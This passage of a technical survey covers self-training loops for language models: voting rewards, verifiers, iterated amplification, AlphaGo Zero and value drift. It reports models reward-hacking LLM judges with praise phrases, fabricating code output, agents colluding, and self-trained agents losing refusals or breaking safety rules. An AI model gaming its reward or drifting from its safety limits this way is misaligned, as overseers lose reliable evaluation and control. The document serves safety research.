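For now, a moving-average teacher looks reasonable for a short run with a trustworthy validation test. A long run needs a teacher that stops updating when progress stalls.

### A slow copy that votes

Bai and colleagues use a slow copy of the student, a moving average, without giving it any extra information. The student learns from majority votes over responses from both models. For each problem, the student generates 24 responses and the copy generates 8. The training program discards responses with unusually low entropy before it counts the votes.

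Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on the MATH problems without the answers. Its score on MATH-500 started at 61.5%. With ordinary voting, the score peaked at 79.2% and ended at 47.5%, and taking more samples per vote only delayed the fall. With the slow copy and the entropy filter, it ended at 79.75%.

The student can outvote the copy. Suppose the student increasingly answers 0, while the copy still answers 42 every time. If the student's other responses are all 42 and the filter removes nothing, 0 wins the vote once it makes up more than two thirds of the student's responses. Until then, the copy's eight votes can keep 0 from being rewarded. In the teacher variant of *Co-rewarding*, the student can't outvote the slow teacher, because the teacher casts all the votes.

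Because the copy follows the student, it probably slows this kind of drift without removing it. The runs showed no decline, but a loop that diverges slowly would look the same for a while. The copy also does not protect against errors that were there at the start.

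## Outside checks on self-generated work

A training loop can't correct the model's initial errors without information about which answers are right. A verifier can supply this information, unlike entropy bonuses and KL penalties. It might run a program, check a proof or compare an answer with a key, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that a model could often produce a correct answer, but its own confidence did not help identify it. They trained a small Transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices (five numbers that summarize what a matrix does) and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1%. The model's first answer was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable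 was correct only 19.2% of the time.

### One round of filtering

The simplest way to use a verifier is to generate answers, check them, keep those that pass and train the next model on them. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct. The checker accepts 90% of correct answers (its true-positive rate, TPR) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate, FPR). Of 1,000 answers, 270 correct and 140 wrong ones pass, so 66% of the kept answers are correct. Bayes' rule gives the general result:

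odds of being correct after checking = odds before × TPR/FPR

Here the ratio is 4.5. If the next model reproduces the proportions in the kept data, a second round raises the correct share to 90% and a third to 97.5%. A majority vote also multiplies the odds in every round, but in favour of whichever answer is most common. The checker increases the share of correct answers even when they start out rare, though it can't help with a problem the model never answers correctly.

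The quality of the filtered data depends heavily on how often the checker accepts wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two checkers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If 30% of the initial answers were correct, one round of filtering with the rule-based checker would leave only correct answers, while 52% of the answers kept by the language model would be correct.

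Feng and colleagues calculated how bad generated data can be before filtering stops working. In their theory, a model sorts examples into two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. The checker accepts correct labels at a rate φ and wrong ones at a rate ψ. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the accepted labels matches the best possible classifier if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite if p is above this limit. The condition means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. The limit is 50% with no checking and 82% with the checker in the example.

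In the eigenvalue task, a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them, which learned from 200,000 examples. Training only on correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

But a stronger model is not always a better checker. Feng and colleagues also had Llama-2 write news summaries and had Llama-3, which writes better summaries, select the best ones. Training on Llama-3's selection worked about as well as training on a random selection, whereas training on Llama-2's own selection produced a model better than the original. They attribute that improvement to new articles, since Llama-2 selected from a larger set than it had trained on.

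### Repeated rounds with a biased checker

The calculation so far assumes the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Now suppose that 1% of the model's answers contain errors that the checker always misses, and that the checker accepts 19% of other wrong answers. Its overall false-positive rate is still about 20%, so testing it before training would show nothing unusual. The table shows what happens if each new model reproduces the kept data.

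| Rounds of filtering | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 30 | 66 | 95 | 91 | 78 | 31 |
| Answers that fool the checker (%) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 69 |
| Answers the checker accepts (%) | 41 | 68 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 97 |

Accuracy peaks after four rounds and then falls, while the share of accepted answers keeps rising. Wrong answers that the checker accepts come to outnumber the correct ones because the checker rejects a tenth of the correct answers in every round. If it accepted every correct answer, the wrong answers it accepts would level off at about 3%.

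Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied selection by taste. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of an image, and the ones that users choose can end up in later training data. Let r(x) measure how much users like image x, and suppose they choose among K images with probabilities proportional to e^r. When K is large, each round of retraining on the chosen images gives

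p_new(x) ∝ p(x) e^(r(x))

This is the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1, and the effect compounds because the reference model changes every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to its maximum while its variance falls to zero, so the model eventually produces only images with the highest reward. Offering fewer choices slows this down, because with K choices an image's probability can grow at most K-fold in a round.

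Selection can reduce variety even when the reward has no explicit preference among categories. In one experiment, researchers generated 50,000 images per round with a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled confidently, whatever the label. Because the classifier's confidence varied by category, the categories' shares became increasingly unequal. When the researchers mixed in two real images for every selected one, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

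Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied where such a loop ends when there is a true answer. In their regression model, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts data points close enough to it. Each round brings the model nearer to the verifier's estimate, apart from sampling noise that vanishes as the sample size grows. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

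For example, let the truth be 0 and the verifier's estimate 0.3. The model starts at −0.5, and each round cuts its distance from the verifier's estimate by a fifth. After k rounds, the model is at

0.3 − 0.8 × 0.8^k

It is within 0.03 of the truth after four rounds, then moves past the truth and settles at 0.3. Fresh real data shift a model in much the same way, but toward the truth.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round they kept the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image error, the retrained generator's best score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. Retraining without the verifier made the images much worse. But the verifier had learned from those same 60,000 images, so the loop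 was recovering information from existing data. With verifiers trained on fewer images, improvement stopped early or reversed.

People's preferences may also change as the model does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which users' preferences and the model influence each other. This mutual influence changes where the loop can settle and adds the risk that the preferences drift.

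### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdicts as rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when errors strike at random, so that the model can't learn to cause them. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. On average, GRPO then changes p at the rate

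p′ = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)², where J = TPR − FPR

If J is positive, the model learns to answer correctly, and errors only slow its learning. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to answer wrongly. The checker in the filtering example has a J of 0.7. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming, learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

Models can tolerate a lot of random verifier error. In a coding experiment reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), peak test reward fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, although each figure comes from a single run. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors can lower final accuracy under a KL penalty, because the penalty stops the model before it reaches the optimum.

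Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals using deliberately corrupted checkers. The checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly" in one run and any containing "python" in another. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

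Rewarding some words did more damage than rewarding others because of the behavior that came with them. A model can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem properly, but the model rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code it couldn't run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would get from an accurate checker. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out.

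The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted errors on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because one-sided errors push every answer in the same direction.

Rejecting correct answers did less harm, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

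Using an accurate checker for one in ten steps was enough to make most plateaus temporary, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Some tasks have a reliable check that takes far less work than finding a solution. He et al. give several examples. An integral may be hard to find, but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. A program may take hours to write but only seconds to run against its tests. A proof may take a mathematician years, but the proof checker Lean can verify it quickly. Their reliability doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't decline as the model changes.

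An outside check can still miss errors it doesn't test for. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, which found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If the problem is mistranslated into Lean, a model can be rewarded for correctly proving the wrong statement.

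Countdown puzzles are also easy to check. In the self-checking experiment described earlier, He and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Rewarding answers that passed the model's own check gave both models higher accuracy on new puzzles than rewarding average log-probability did, without a collapse in accuracy.

Self-checking may work less well on problems whose answers are hard to check. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model checking answers without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. The strong generator's mistakes were presumably more convincing.

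A training loop can also generate its own tasks. In proposer-solver training, a proposer writes the tasks and a solver attempts them. He et al. describe two such systems, which get their rewards in different ways.

Absolute Zero uses programming tasks and gets the correct answers by running code. For example, the proposer may write a short program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output, which is then checked by running the program. The system needs no human-written problems or solutions, and a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is popular. However, the reward only measures whether the solver is right about the code, and a later section describes a loss of safety after Absolute Zero training.

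R-Zero rewards its proposer for tasks on which the solver is about 50% confident, with a penalty for repetition. This keeps the solver's samples from all agreeing, since full agreement would give GRPO no training signal. But the solver is rewarded for matching the majority vote of its samples, so He and colleagues class R-Zero with the methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. A label that only half the samples support is also less trustworthy than one that nearly all support. He and colleagues did not include R-Zero in their long training runs, but their results for majority votes suggest that its solver could collapse in the same way. The proposer's new tasks might delay this, but generating them doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

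Checking a small part of a model's work can be enough to keep training stable. Gupta and Joshi report that requiring a Lean proof of the majority answer worked almost as well as using true answers. One model averaged 35.40 over nine maths tests with the proof requirement and 35.56 with true answers. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

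Even a poor checker can help if training doesn't rely on it completely. In a third study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a checker accepted were correct. Giving the accepted answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every rejected answer made results worse. Discarding removes any correct answers the checker wrongly rejects, while extra weighting keeps them in the vote.

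### Tasks with no cheap check

A simple program can't check whether medical advice is sound or a story is well written, so developers often use another language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria to score. The judge is separate from the model being trained, but that model can still learn which outputs the judge scores highly.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. During training, a judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The models learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the scores without improving the predictions.

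The team made three changes. For some tasks, a program checked the prediction and gave it full marks or none, and the team combined the judge's scores with these results in a 9 to 1 ratio. The judge's instructions now required an exact match when only one output was correct, so praise earned no credit in those cases. The team also extracted the prediction from the response and showed the judge only that, which kept out any praise in the model's reasoning.

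*Qwen-AgentWorld* credits the program's verdict with anchoring the reward, but doesn't separate its effect from the effects of the other changes. If the 9-to-1 ratio is a weighting of scores for the same prediction, the program's verdict is probably too weak to work alone. Both scores go up to 25, so praise that raises the judge's average rating by one point adds 4.5 to the combined reward, while failing the program's check lowers it by only 2.5.

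Gupta and Joshi found similar behaviour in many studies. In one, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the models learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on known weaknesses prevented such collapses, but a new search found other inputs that fooled it between 8.75% and 31% of the time. In another study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps but never exploited the other two.

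AI judges make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. By one estimate, nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Better judges also can't fix a bad rubric. When models trained on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the responses didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared the responses without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts, so training had raised the scores at the expense of qualities the rubric left out.

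## Iterated amplification and search-based self-improvement

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, designed iterated amplification for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge reliably. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can be sure which is better, and the results could take ten years to arrive. But a planner can split the question into smaller ones that a model may be able to answer, such as what each design costs and which passengers it serves badly.

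In each cycle, a person puts subquestions to copies of the current model, one at a time, and combines their answers. This step is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, the model trains to give the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Its copies can then handle easy subquestions, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those next. According to a comment on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an online summary of the scheme, if the person always consults two copies, the model could imitate one person after the first cycle, three after the second and 2ⁿ − 1 after n cycles, or the equivalent of 1,023 people after ten.

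### Why alignment might survive

Suppose the first model is aligned, meaning it acts as the person would want. If amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, every later model is aligned by induction, however capable it becomes. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists both conditions as necessary, along with a third, that at least some people can keep improving their results by delegating to better assistants.

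Imitation is important to the argument because a model trained to copy answers is not rewarded for finding a judge's weaknesses, whereas a model trained to maximize the judge's score is. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use the amplified system to define a reward, which would reintroduce this problem.

Distillation can fail because imitation is never perfect. Critics point out that a model can match a person's answers in every test and still have properties the tests missed. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also send a hidden radio signal. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is unrealistic, and he wants a smarter overseer with some access to the model's internals to look for such side effects. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes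 a version in which the amplified system inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

That overseer contains copies of the model, so it may share the model's weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that many alignment schemes rely on helper models that the main model could exploit. It rates the main model's ability to exploit them as high in imitation-based amplification and medium in ordinary imitation learning.

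Amplification can fail even if every copy is harmless. Well-meaning people who each follow simple rules on slips of paper could together run a program that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not affect what it did. Christiano replies that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, and that he wants to combine the copies without introducing those pressures. Designers can use this reply to identify what to avoid, but not to test whether a large system has avoided it.

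Some questions may also be impossible to split into manageable parts. One critic imagines a relay of workers who know only arithmetic and have one day each, and asks how they could invent an optimization method that requires calculus. Christiano thinks resolving this disagreement requires experiments on simpler tasks. He also awarded prizes for good criticism in *Prize for probable problems*, including $5,000 to Wei Dai for a discussion of whether a model can learn corrigibility (roughly, staying helpful and under the user's control) in small pieces.

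### Making the copies more reliable

Combining many copies of a model multiplies the chances of failure. Suppose each copy fails independently 0.1% of the time, and any one failure among ten copies is enough to ruin the combined answer. The failure rate is then about 1% after one cycle, 10% after two and 63% after three.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on the proposals. In the best case, the group fails only when at least two of the three fail, which reduces a small failure rate q to about 3q². Adding such a vote to each cycle gives

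q = 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰

ε_new = 3q² − 2q³

where ε is the failure rate before the cycle. If it starts at 0.1%, it falls to 0.03% and then to 0.003%. If it starts at 1%, it rises to 2.6%, 13% and 86%. The break-even point is about 0.35%, so voting helps only if the first model is already very reliable.

Voting also works only if the copies fail independently and can recognize a good proposal. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and when most of them are wrong, voting makes the error more likely, as it does with majority-vote rewards. A single hostile copy could also sway the vote if it were much more capable than the others.

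Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He wanted to make such inputs harder to find by splitting each question so finely that no copy of the model sees a dangerous input whole. He later accepted that this can't work alone, because a system that passes small pieces between copies can still carry out any computation, including a harmful one.

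### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the person's role. In one task, the model saw a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges 64 items, and had to find where an item ends up after k applications. The program split this question in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

The other tasks included finding the shortest route between two points in a network and evaluating a chain of 64 definitions.

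The model learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers, and at worst needed modestly more training steps than a model trained on those answers. Each question took about twice as much computation. A second model learned to imitate the program and did most of the splitting, so the program had to show how to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

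Errors can still build up from level to level. If the model copies each level's answers with 99% accuracy and errors are independent, its accuracy five levels up, on powers from 32 to 63, is 0.99³¹, or 73%. Copying with 99.9% accuracy raises that to 97%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, in which the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level below.

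The structure of the permutation task prevents errors from reinforcing themselves. The program always gives the true result of applying the permutation once, and each larger power depends only on smaller ones. Improving the answers for smaller powers therefore corrects the answers for larger ones.

The route-finding task is more circular, because the program queries the model for the first step of a route, then uses the model's own distance estimates to choose between two suggestions. But it also checks that each suggested step exists in the real network. In all five tasks, a moving average of the model over about 1,000 batches answered the subquestions. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

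These results show that the loop can be stable when problems are split correctly and the answers to the simplest parts are true. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that people can split real problems this way.

### Recent experiments with recursive models

The closest recent experiments use models that call themselves. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model receives a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment and writes code to examine the prompt and run copies of itself on parts of it. In the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter model improved substantially after training on filtered transcripts from a 480-billion-parameter model. Because a larger model produced the transcripts, this was ordinary distillation, not a self-training loop.

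*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to delegate. Supervised training raised its average score by 12.4 percentage points, and the top-level copy needed a third as many turns. Reinforcement learning raised the average by 6.8 points and improved seven of eight tasks, but did not make the model noticeably more efficient. Both papers train a model to delegate well, whereas Christiano's scheme trains it to answer without delegating and then uses the improved model in the next cycle.

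*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) is closer to the 2018 tasks. It trains small Transformers on expressions written either as one continuous calculation or as nested subproblems that return their results. The training targets are correct calculations, so the models are never trained on their own mistakes.

Splitting a task can also make performance much worse. *DAR* (2026) tested models on applying written rules, either directly or with a supervisor that could call the same model up to 50 times. The table gives accuracy for two of the models.

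| Model and task | Direct answer | With recursive calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, airline rules | 0.863 | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.1, legal rules with numeric answers | 0.692 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5.1, legal rules with yes-or-no answers | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, legal rules with yes-or-no answers | 0.591 | 0.697 |

A numeric answer may need every intermediate result to be right, while a yes-or-no answer can still be correct after some mistakes. If each of twenty independent steps is 90% accurate, all of them succeed only 12% of the time. This difference between answer types may explain the pattern, but poor use of the recursive software could also have contributed. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that deeper recursion led models to make redundant calls and break the required output format. If a training program distilled results like those on the airline rules, the next model would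 be worse than the one it replaced.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how well amplification can work when the task supplies its own corrections. It learned Go starting from random play, with no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores possible continuations. The network trains to predict both the move probabilities that the search recommends and the actual winner, which the program determines from the rules.

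This method is a form of expert iteration, in which a network learns to imitate a search, which serves as the expert. Christiano's scheme has the same structure, but it replaces the search with a person's way of splitting questions into smaller ones and has no outside measure of success.

At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimated outcome after that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves and c is a constant.

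Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%, but B's average outcome is better by 0.2 (10 percentage points in the chance of winning). With c = 1 and 1,600 tries, the two moves' scores balance when the search has tried A about 177 times and B about 1,423. Training therefore moves the network toward 11% for A and 89% for B. If both moves had the same value, the tries would split 90 to 10, and training would leave the probabilities unchanged. A majority vote would favour A in both cases.

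The search can still go wrong if the estimated outcomes are wrong, but training on the results of finished games corrects those estimates. If the network estimates a 70% chance of winning from positions where it wins half the time, training lowers the estimate. Random noise also made up a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search could try moves to which the network had given low probabilities. Training drew on the latest 500,000 games so that no single batch dominated.

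AlphaGo Zero also tested new networks before using them to generate training games. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it had to win more than 55% of them to pass. By chance, a network of equal strength would pass about 2% of the time, and one with a 48% chance of winning each game would pass about 0.2% of the time.

Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, without the swings or forgetting they had expected from earlier work. After three days, the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, so the network could still learn much from the search.

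The 55% test was not essential. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which always generated games with its latest network. It won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the loop stayed stable mainly because of search and true game outcomes.

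### What the Go programs failed to learn

A stable loop can still leave serious errors uncorrected. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. This took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs.

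The opponent won by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo did not detect. More search helped only partly, as the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The same strategy beat other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. But a retrained opponent beat the strengthened program in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent found an unrelated weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

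The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo reliably beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, again won by capturing a ring. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either.

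Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself is a likely cause. Two copies of a network that misjudge rings in the same way seldom exploit each other's mistake, so their games contain little evidence of it. A 400-game match between them would not reveal it for the same reason. The rules always score a game correctly, but the results correct the network only about positions that come up in its games. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites such attacks as a reason to want proofs of correct play.

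### What open-ended tasks lack

Most of the conditions that helped AlphaGo Zero are missing when a model gives policy advice or designs a research project. The rules of Go determine who wins and exactly what position follows each move, so the program can try millions of continuations at no risk. A transit planner has no such simulator and might wait a decade for a result, which could depend on events unrelated to the plan.

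Without outside results, repeated amplification can only approach the answer that the person and the copies would reach with unlimited time. Christiano accepts this limit, but believes people with enough time to think would reach good enough answers. If their reasoning settles on a mistake, further cycles will train the model to reproduce that mistake more efficiently.

In most fields, later experiments or failures in use reveal errors that people missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI alignment research cannot safely rely on this process, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

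Developers can recreate some of the missing conditions. AlphaGo Zero normally resigned games it evaluated as lost, but its developers disabled resignation in 10% of games to measure how often those evaluations were wrong. Developers of an amplification loop could similarly mix questions with known answers into its subquestions and stop the loop if accuracy on them fell. The Go attacks are a reason to also train a separate model to search for failures, since ordinary questions may never expose them.

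## Drift in values and its correction between training rounds

The argument that iterated amplification keeps a model aligned depends on every round preserving what the model refuses, prefers and aims at. An ordinary training signal does not ensure this. For example, a reward for working code depends on whether the code runs, so a model that has become more willing to answer dangerous requests can earn the same reward.

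Values can change even when the reward ignores them, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. Let R be the reward and V a measure of some value, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. A small training step of size η that raises R changes V by about

ΔV ≈ η ∇V · ∇R

To first order, a training step that increases the reward also changes the model's refusal rate unless the gradients of the two are perpendicular. These changes mostly cancel if their sign varies from step to step, but they add up if one sign dominates. Suppose each step lowers the refusal rate by an average of 0.02 percentage points. A test with a few hundred prompts could not detect the effect of one step, but after 500 steps the refusal rate has fallen by 10 percentage points. The reward rises throughout, so the drop is not visible in the training curves.

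### Safety scores after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four released models that had been trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model practises on programming tasks it writes itself. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe, before and after this training. The requests come from HarmBench (400), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000).

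| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 |

All 12 scores fell. Some of the drops on the smaller tests could be chance, since the first model gave only 18 more unsafe responses out of 400 on HarmBench. Chance is unlikely to explain the drops on SALAD-Bench, because that test is large. The two coder models also nearly stopped refusing requests for malicious code. Their refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

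Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety trended downward throughout. They note that models can become less safe even when the self-generated data contain nothing openly harmful.

These comparisons are with the same models before training, so they don't show that self-written tasks are worse for safety than human-written ones. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Self-training could add many more rounds of training in which nobody chooses the data.

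SEAgent, a computer-using agent that sets its own curriculum, also became less safe after self-training. It had previously refused a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after self-training it began editing the video when given the same request. On a test of risky computer tasks, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

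### Drift without any change in weights

Many agents also learn by keeping notes on past tasks, which they read before starting new ones. Their behaviour can then drift while their weights stay frozen. This drift is easier to undo, because deleting the notes restores the original agent, but it can happen much faster.

Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarize its strategies over three rounds of software tasks. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Adding an instruction to treat the summaries as references and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9%.

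In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, although it would have passed a test that ended at round 50.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how rewarded experience can override training. They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model to use a coding tool on maths problems. The model then worked through easy problems, with its earlier choices and rewards kept in its prompt, before facing hard ones. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one, and using the tool reduced the reward by 0.5 compared with reasoning without it. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than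 about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

Avoiding the tool on easy problems was therefore sensible, but the habit carried over to hard ones. After five rounds, the version trained with GRPO used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the GRPO version went from 4.4 points ahead of it to 5.1 points behind.

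Han and colleagues also had eight agents choose repeatedly whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents joined and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent could therefore expect to gain by colluding if it thought success was more likely than not. Training against collusion lowered its initial rate, but when only two or four colluders were needed, early successes encouraged the others and the rate climbed. In one run, the number of colluders went from five to seven to all eight. After the same training, when success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged collusion, and it often nearly disappeared.

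In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first worked on tasks while it could rewrite either its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. It then faced new tasks with rewriting switched off. It completed 47.2% of these, compared with 35.7% for an identical assistant that had never rewritten anything. However, it broke a safety rule on 43.9% of them, while the other assistant broke none.

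That contrast overstates the risk, because an automated search had adjusted the tasks to find cases where only the self-modifying assistant failed. Across all 3,435 attempts during the search, the failure rates were 32% and 24%. This is a fairer comparison, although the search was still looking for failures. Changes to tools did the most damage. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, so any later task that used the tool without requesting removal could leak them.

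### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering self-generated data for objectionable content may not prevent drift. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers, and the copy also came to prefer owls. They called this effect subliminal learning.

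They proved that something like this must happen under simple conditions. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then shifts the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's training data respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one small gradient step of size ε to reduce the squared difference, its parameters shift by

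Δ_S = ε Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the overlap between the two shifts is

Δ_T · Δ_S = ε |J Δ_T|²

A square is never negative, so the student's step points toward the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction, whatever the data are about. If the teacher's shift came from a small step that improved some objective, the student's step also improves that objective, or at least doesn't worsen it.

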